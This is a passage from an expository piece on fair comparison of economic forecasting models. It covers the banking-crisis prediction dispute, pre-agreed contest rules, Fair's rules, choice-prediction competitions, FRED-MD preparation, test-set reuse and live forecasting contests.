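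They therefore defined global credit growth for each country as average growth in all the other countries. On its own, this version gave the trees a ROC-AUC of only 0.58, and the equivalent version of the other global indicator gave 0.62. But a model with both domestic and global credit growth could in principle still identify the year. If credit grew by 5 points in one country and by an average of 3 in the other 16, the total is 5 + 16 × 3 = 53, which is the same for every country that year. Trees are poor at learning such sums, so the effect may be small, and a recursive test rules it out.

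### The same score in similar years

Bluwstein and colleagues ran such a test as a check. For each year from 1946 to 2016, they trained the models on data ending two years earlier. The table compares the ROC-AUCs from this test with those from their main test and from Beutel's test with all ten indicators.

| Method | Bluwstein, random folds | Bluwstein, recursive, 1946–2016 | Bluwstein, recursive, 1946–2003 | Bluwstein, recursive, 2004–2016 | Beutel, recursive, 2005–2016 |
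|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.704 | 0.867 | 0.852 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.748 | 0.870 | – |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.846 | 0.521 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.872 | – |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.700 | 0.911 | 0.629 |
| Single decision tree | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.727 | 0.867 | 0.544 |

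In the recursive test, the trees' lead over the regression halves from 0.048 to 0.024, and no difference between methods is significant at the 5 percent level in any of the three periods. The ranking is also unstable, since the support vector machine, which fits a curved boundary between calm and pre-crisis years, came last before 2004 and first afterwards. The study's conclusion that machine learning also wins in recursive forecasting is therefore too strong.

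Even these figures involve some hindsight. Because the share of pre-crisis years in the training data changes over time, the team balanced each training set, either by duplicating pre-crisis years or by discarding calm ones. For each method, they report only the version with the higher ROC-AUC. This favors methods whose results vary most between the two versions, and the trees' lead of 0.024 could have been larger or smaller if the team had chosen one version in advance.

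The period may also matter with random folds. Bluwstein and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the 901 observations for which they had separate figures for business and household loans, most of them from after the Second World War. With the original indicators, the trees and the regression both had a ROC-AUC of 0.83. But the trees still did better than the regression on a larger subset with house prices, so it is not clear that the older data explain their lead.

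For the years since 2004, logistic regression performed similarly in the two studies, with ROC-AUCs of 0.867 and 0.852. The random forest was nearly as good as the regression in one study but almost useless in the other.

Those years provide little evidence for a general ranking. Beutel's 60 pre-crisis quarters come from nine crises, eight of which began between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. Even if the nine crises were independent and the calm periods unlimited, a ROC-AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.08. That is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in Bluwstein's recursive test for 1946 to 2016.

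Beutel and colleagues report that the regression's lead in relative usefulness is statistically significant. They refitted the models on 1,000 resampled versions of the training data and scored them all on the same test period. The regression would therefore probably have won in this period with somewhat different training data, but the test does not show whether it would win with a different set of crises. They also warn against overinterpreting a test dominated by one global crisis.

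### Why one forest failed

The forest's failure in Beutel's test is too large to dismiss as noise, but it may be due more to the data and settings than to the method. Only 13 of Beutel's 22 crises began before the test period, whereas Bluwstein's dataset has more than 30 crises from before 2004. Using quarterly data adds observations but not crises. Each crisis provides up to eight consecutive pre-crisis quarters that closely resemble each other, so a forest can easily fit features peculiar to one crisis that don't generalize to others.

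The tuning may have made this worse. Beutel and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation on data from before the test period, holding out blocks of 12 quarters for all countries at once, with no gap between each block and the training data. Each of the eight quarters before a crisis appeared in 12 held-out blocks. In 7 of those blocks, some of the other seven pre-crisis quarters were in the training data. This rewards memorization, though less than random folds would. The resulting settings put no penalty on extra splits in the single decision tree. For the forest, they made nine of the ten indicators available at every split, which makes the trees similar and reduces the benefit of averaging them.

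The starting date can matter as much as the settings. Holopainen and Sarlin's *Toward robust early-warning models* (2016) compared conventional and machine-learning methods on European data and included a recursive test. In an earlier version (2015), machine learning generally did better, particularly when several models were combined. Beutel and colleagues deliberately used the same test window and got the opposite result.

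Beutel and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that more than 95 percent of the pre-crisis periods in the earlier study came after the split, so the first models had only a handful to learn from. In their own data, nearly 60 percent came before it. The shortage of early examples is a good reason to distrust the earlier result, but it does not explain why machine learning won. The few early crises may have been easy to separate perfectly from calm periods, which would make the coefficients of a logistic regression grow without limit and its first forecasts unreliable. They mention this danger in general but do not show that it occurred.

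### Newer contests

More recent studies have compared more methods without settling the dispute. du Plessis and Fritsche (2025), in *New forecasting methods for an old problem*, tested 13 algorithms on 147 years of crises in 17 countries, using recursive forecasts. Random forests and boosted trees did best and consistently beat traditional regressions. The best methods got 77 percent of forecasts right, which is a weak result for such rare events if the figure is plain accuracy.

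This result is evidence against Beutel's verdict because the forecasts were recursive. But it comes from a long dataset like Bluwstein's, so it may not hold for a few decades of quarterly data. In *A Horse Race of Machine‐Learning Methods to Predict Banking Crises*, du Plessis compares 13 algorithms on four decades of quarterly data, but for 19 emerging and developed economies.

A more direct test would start from one of the original studies and change one choice at a time. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2023) made this easier by publishing their code and data in *Replication Material for "Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction"*. An economist could, for example, restrict the data to the years since 1970, switch to Beutel's list of crises, or use Beutel's settings for the forest, and see which change makes the forest fail.

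### Credit growth and the yield curve

The evidence that credit booms precede crises holds whichever method forecasts better. In Beutel and colleagues' regression on their full dataset, a one-standard-deviation increase in credit relative to its trend raises the probability of being in a pre-crisis period by 3.8 percentage points, from an average of about 9.5 percent. Bluwstein and colleagues also found that credit growth was among the most important predictors in both the machine-learning models and logistic regression.

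Their other main predictor is the slope of the yield curve, the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate. It averaged −0.34 percentage points in the two years before a crisis and 0.85 at other times. Banks tend to borrow for short periods and lend for longer ones, so a flat or negative slope reduces their profits. It may also push investors toward riskier assets. Beutel's data contain no long-term interest rates, so the study provides no evidence for or against this finding.

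A negative slope is also a well-known sign of a coming recession, and recessions often accompany crises, so Bluwstein and colleagues looked separately at the 26 pre-crisis observations for crises that did not coincide with or follow a recession. The domestic slope still predicted these crises, but the global slope did not. The global slope may predict crises partly because it predicts recessions.

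The evidence on global credit growth comes largely from one event. The team measured each indicator's importance with Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction into contributions from its inputs. Global credit growth was by far the most important indicator for the crisis of 2007–2008, but not for earlier ones. It also mattered less with the strictest folds. It could still be a good warning sign for the next global crisis.

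For other indicators, the results depend more on data preparation. The current account balance, which is negative when a country spends more abroad than it earns there, has the largest coefficient in Beutel's regression but is among the least important indicators in Bluwstein's models. Beutel uses the level of the balance and Bluwstein uses its change over two years, so a country with a steady deficit of 8 percent of GDP looks vulnerable in Beutel's study and unremarkable in Bluwstein's. Du Plessis and Fritsche found that investment mattered most, although their data cover the same number of countries and about the same period as Bluwstein's.

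The choice of method matters most for claims about how the indicators interact. Bluwstein and colleagues report that crisis risk rises sharply once credit growth exceeds about 3 percent a year, and that a domestic credit boom is especially dangerous when the global yield curve is flat. Their logistic regression has no terms for such thresholds and combinations, so if these patterns were strong and stable, the trees should forecast new crises clearly better than the regression. In the recursive test they did not. The patterns may still be real, since the test could easily have missed a modest advantage, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence that credit booms are dangerous.

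## Shared rules and test sets for comparing models

The two teams in the banking-crisis dispute made their choices separately, so each could defend its own result. Rival economists can avoid this by agreeing on the rules before anyone sees a forecast. They can also use a dataset that someone else has prepared, or forecast data that do not exist yet.

### A contest agreed in advance

Suppose two economists in an invented country have quarterly data from 1970 to 2025. One believes in the Phillips curve and predicts the change in inflation from the unemployment rate. The other believes that inflation returns to the rate people expect in the long run, as measured by a survey:

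*inflation over the next year = inflation now + c × (long-run expected inflation − inflation now) + error*

Before running any forecasts, they sign the following agreement:

| Choice | What they agree | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Consumer price inflation over the next four quarters | Switching to another inflation measure or horizon after seeing the results |
| Data vintage | Inputs as they stood on each forecast date, outcomes as they stood on June 30, 2026 | Inputs that include later revisions, and waiting for a favorable revision |
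| Preparation | No removal of outliers; all averages and seasonal factors from past data only | Leakage, and dropping awkward quarters |
| Split and gap | 80 forecasts, one per quarter from 2005 to 2024, with refitting each time on outcomes already known | A favorable start date, and training on future outcomes |
| Tuning | Ten versions of each model, compared on data up to 2004 | Choosing a version by its test score, or tuning one model harder |
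| Benchmark | Inflation over the past four quarters | An easy opponent |
| Score | Mean squared error | Choosing the score that favors one model |
| Test | Diebold–Mariano test at the 5 percent level, with a bandwidth of 8 | Choosing the bandwidth that gives the desired result |
| Defeat | An error significantly higher than the rival's and at least 10 percent higher | Arguing afterwards about what counts as losing |

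The rival modelers agree that a model must beat the benchmark to win. Each side writes down which events would excuse a failure, such as a new official definition of unemployment.

The mean squared errors are 2.25 for the benchmark, 1.96 for the Phillips curve and 1.44 for the expectations model. The difference between the last two is 0.52. If its long-run variance is 4, the standard error is √(4/80), or about 0.22, and the test statistic is 2.33, which is above the threshold of 2.26 for this bandwidth. The Phillips curve's error is also 36 percent higher than its rival's, so its supporter has lost.

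With a bandwidth of 16, the threshold would have been about 2.57, so she could have avoided losing by choosing that bandwidth afterwards, even if the statistic had stayed the same. If she later discovers that her model forecasts core inflation better than its rival, that is a good reason for another contest, but it does not change the result of this one. She has conceded that her equation, with a constant slope and this measure of unemployment, forecasts consumer prices worse than the rival equation, not that unemployment has no effect on inflation.

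The agreement also covers an insignificant result. If the true difference is 0.5, a test with this standard error has only about an even chance of detecting it, so such a result would not settle which model is better.

### Fair's rules for large models

In *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, Ray Fair proposes four rules for comparing models. All the models should forecast the same period, because some periods are harder to forecast than others. Apart from data revisions, the forecasts should use no future information, including future values of variables that a model takes as given. (Meese and Rogoff deliberately broke this rule in the models' favor.) Economists should score the forecasts against the latest revised data. Finally, the people who built a model should make its forecasts, because outsiders can easily misuse a complicated model. Fair admits that this requires trust, but the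 builders can publish their programs so that others can reproduce the results.

Instead of only comparing errors, Fair regresses the actual change in a variable on two forecasts of it:

*actual change = α + β × change forecast by model A + γ × change forecast by model B + error*

If model A contains all the useful information in model B and more, β should differ from zero and γ should not. A model with larger errors than its rival can still have a significant coefficient, which means that its forecasts contain information the rival's forecasts lack.

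Fair used this regression to judge DSGE forecasts favorably for output and unfavorably for prices. The table shows the results for 97 two-quarter-ahead forecasts from the New York Fed's model, with *t*-statistics in parentheses.

| Variable | Coefficient on the DSGE forecast | Coefficient on the forecast from past values |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.12 (6.8) | 0.38 (1.5) |
| Price level | −0.01 (−0.1) | 0.61 (5.1) |

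In 12 regressions for output, covering four sets of DSGE forecasts, the DSGE coefficient was always significant or very nearly so. The other coefficient was significant only twice, once with a negative sign. But for investment two and four quarters ahead, the New York Fed's forecasts added no information beyond past values.

A comparison deserves some suspicion when the person who designs it also has a model in it. In Fair and Shiller's *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation*, Fair's own model came out as a good aggregator of information. The DSGE models' success with output is more convincing in this respect, because Fair had long criticized such models and found the result puzzling.

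Fair worries most about hindsight built into a model's equations. For example, the New York Fed's model is tested on a period that covers the 2008 crisis, and it includes financial frictions, which many economists added to their models after that crisis.

### Theories of risky choice meet new experiments

Experimental economists can solve the problem of hindsight by producing new data. Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth organized the first choice-prediction competitions, each with one dataset for estimation and another for the contest. Both datasets were collected with the same methods and from the same pool of subjects, and their decision problems were drawn at random from the same distribution, according to Hebrew University's *1st Choice Prediction Competition* page. *A choice prediction competition* (2010) reports that when people learned about lotteries from experience, the best predictions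 came from models that assume people rely on small samples.

Erev, Ert, Plonsky and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, describe a larger contest held in 2015. They published people's choices in 90 problems, each offering two lotteries. Contestants then submitted computer programs to predict choices in 60 new problems, which the organizers revealed a day after the deadline. Every program also had to reproduce 14 well-known patterns of behavior, such as loss aversion.

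The organizers also published their own model, BEAST. It assumes that people compare the lotteries' average payoffs and also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes with a bias, such as thinking only of the worst one. Unlike prospect theory, it doesn't give each payoff and probability a distorted value.

Of the 25 entries, 21 reproduced all 14 patterns and entered the ranking. The top 12 were all variants of BEAST. The winner's typical error in predicting the share of people who chose a lottery was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for the original BEAST. The three entries closest to prospect theory all finished below the top 12 or failed to qualify. But 14 of the 25 teams built on BEAST, which the organizers had given them, so the top 12 places are not independent successes.

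A second large contest followed in 2018, with 20 entries and another 60 unseen problems. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, express each model's accuracy as the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice equally well:

| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees using BEAST's predictions and mechanisms | 1 | 23.7 |
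| Best entry without machine learning, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only entry without any behavioral theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The entry without theory did significantly worse than the winner, but 14 other entries did not. The contest therefore showed that behavioral theory helps when there are only 210 problems to learn from, but not which of the leading models was best. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that theory can also help when there is much more data.

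The organizers then compared BEAST with prospect theory on choices without feedback, the kind prospect theory was designed for. BEAST's typical error was 10 percentage points, compared with 14 for the better of two versions of prospect theory. This should have put BEAST at a disadvantage, because its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback. Its smaller error is therefore good evidence against those versions of prospect theory as ways to forecast average choices in randomly selected problems.

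### A common dataset for macroeconomics

Macroeconomists can compare models on the same data, even though they can't create new recessions to test them on. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains FRED-MD, a set of more than 120 monthly US series that Michael McCracken and Serena Ng introduced in 2016. It comes with code for making the series stationary, removing outliers and filling gaps.

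Researchers who use this dataset still prepare it differently. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) treats values more than ten interquartile ranges from the median as missing, drops series with more than 5 percent missing, which leaves 122, and fills the remaining gaps with a statistical model of common factors. *Data-Driven Tuning Parameter Selection for High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2024) keeps 127 series and fills gaps with each series' average. Running either procedure once on the whole sample lets the test data influence the preparation.

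The vintages also differ. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, uses the August 2025 vintage of FRED-MD for all its test periods. *MACROCAST* (2026) uses the vintages available at each date and scores forecasts against figures released about six months after the month in question. Its vintages grow from 112 series in 1999 to 126 in 2024. Two scores on "FRED-MD" may therefore come from quite different tests. For US output, economists can use the Philadelphia Fed's collection of old vintages, which *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses to reproduce what policymakers knew at the time.

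When a paper describes its rules in full, readers can see whether it treated the models equally. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) compares models on FRED-QD, the quarterly version of the dataset, and re-estimates neural networks every two years but the other models every quarter. The longer interval is understandable because neural networks take longer to train, but it could put them at a disadvantage when the economy changes quickly.

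### How a shared test set wears out

A good score on a test set is weaker evidence for a model the more often researchers have used that set. Suppose 100 teams guess at random whether inflation will rise in each of 100 past quarters. The best team will be right about 62 percent of the time on average. If the scores and forecasts are public, another researcher can take the teams that scored above 50 percent, roughly 46 of them, and forecast whatever most of them guessed for each quarter. That forecast will be right in about 72 percent of the same quarters, but in only 50 percent of new ones.

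Researchers who start from the model that did best on a public archive use a little information from its test set, usually without intending to. *It's TIME* (2026), a study of forecasting benchmarks, reports that gains on popular test sets have been slowing, which makes it harder to distinguish real progress from noise and quirks of the data. Pretraining makes the problem worse because the archive may be part of a model's training data.

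Organizers of a forecasting contest can keep the outcomes secret until it ends. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues did this in most of their M competitions, which began in 1982 and compare methods for forecasting large collections of time series. The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 series, and its winner combined a standard statistical method with a neural network. These contests provide evidence about forecasting methods but little about rival economic theories, because contestants did not have to explain the series. Once the organizers publish the outcomes, later forecasters can see them while building their models.

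### Forecasts registered before the event

Forecasters who register their predictions before an event can't choose a model by its score on that event, and the outcome can't leak in through pretraining or data preparation. But they have to wait for the outcomes. The two economists in the invented contest could run their 80 forecasts on past data in an afternoon, while registering one forecast each quarter would take them about 21 years, including a year's wait for the last outcome.

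The M6 competition was the first in the series to run live. For a year from March 2022, teams forecast the relative returns of 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds in 12 four-week rounds. They gave the probability that each asset would finish in each fifth of the ranking. The benchmark gave every asset a 20 percent chance of finishing in each fifth.

In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) report that only 38 of the 163 teams that started on time beat this benchmark over the year, and only 3 beat it in every round. In a parallel contest, 47 teams had better risk-adjusted returns than an equal investment in all the assets. The results bear on the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all available information, but Makridakis and colleagues neither accept nor reject it, partly because a year is too short to separate skill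 from luck. Participation also fell, from 163 new submissions in the first round to 63 in the last, and the organizers reused old forecasts for teams that did not send new ones.

Official statistics allow quicker contests, because forecasters can estimate a figure shortly before it is published. Eurostat's *European Statistics Awards Programme*, which ran from 2022 to 2025, included three such rounds. According to Eurostat, the first round, on producer prices, industrial production and tourism, attracted 82 teams. The last, on exports and imports, ran from October 2024 to March 2025 with 35 teams. The accuracy prizes rewarded estimates close to the published figures, regardless of the theory behind them.

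Newer projects automate the process. *TS-Arena* (2025) is a platform that accepts forecasts only before the data exist, and its first year covered energy series. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests language models on live estimates of US indicators such as GDP. The prompt tells the models to use all available information, including other forecasters' consensus, so a good score might mean only that a model copied the consensus.

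Short live tests may also be too weak to detect much. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compares pretrained and conventional forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, using an analysis script fixed in advance. To look for contamination, the researchers checked whether the pretrained models' advantage shrank on new data. They found no significant drop, but they had only 14 forecast dates and some standard errors were as high as 0.36 percentage points, so they could have missed a drop of 0.7 points.

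A model can also have an advantage on new data from a familiar series. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that this advantage remains when the test period is later than the training data. Registration therefore shows whether a model can forecast the next months of that series, but not whether it would forecast an unfamiliar series as well.

### When the rules favor one side

A common set of rules can favor the models built for its target, as in the dispute between BEAST and prospect theory. In 2022 Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia compared 58 models of risky choice on 19 datasets, and a version of prospect theory performed best. They had left out BEAST and other models that require simulation because these are hard to fit.

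In *Beyond analytic bounds*, Agassi and Plonsky (2024) repeated the comparison with BEAST and a more flexible version called AdaBEAST. They first dropped four datasets, three because of mislabeled problems and one because the same problems appeared in both the training and test sets. On the remaining data, prospect theory still did best for people whose other choices were in the training data. AdaBEAST came fifth on problems with both gains and losses and tenth on problems with gains only.

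The ranking changed under the conditions of the earlier competitions. AdaBEAST beat all 58 models on the only two datasets that contained only randomly selected problems. When the task was to predict new people's choices in problems with gains and losses, both versions of BEAST were in the top three and did not differ significantly from prospect theory. Plonsky helped to create BEAST, and the team designed AdaBEAST after the original comparison, so its results are weaker evidence than a win in a contest with unseen data. But they show that prospect theory's win depended on which problems, people and models were eligible for the comparison.

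The test period can matter just as much. *LGB+* (2026) compares ten forecasts of US inflation one quarter ahead. On one score based on squared errors, the professional forecasters came sixth between 2007 and 2019 and first between 2022 and early 2025. TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, fell from first to fourth. The later period has only 13 quarters, so it is weak evidence about which forecast will be best in future, but it casts doubt on the earlier ranking.

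Economists can report the ranking under several defensible sets of rules, as Rossi and Inoue do for different estimation windows. The two inflation economists could agree in advance on two inflation measures, two horizons and two scores, which makes eight comparisons. Suppose the expectations model wins all four comparisons on consumer prices and the Phillips curve wins three of the four on core inflation. The choice of inflation measure then matters more than the horizon or the score, and neither economist can claim that their model forecasts better in general. The eight comparisons are not independent, because the same shocks affect all of them. The economists should also say beforehand which comparison decides their dispute, or each will emphasize the ones their model won.

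Economists who build models for policy analysis object instead that they never aimed to forecast well. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* post on Fair's work agrees that a model can mimic a purely statistical one, such as a vector autoregression, and still be useless for estimating the effects of policy. But it argues that a model that can't even mimic a statistical one deserves no attention for any purpose.

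A model may estimate the effect of a tax cut well and still forecast inflation badly, because most changes in inflation have other causes. But its builders should name something it does predict, such as how much more households that receive the tax cut will spend, and agree to test it against rival models on that prediction. If they reject every possible test, they can't cite the model's forecasts as evidence for their policy advice.
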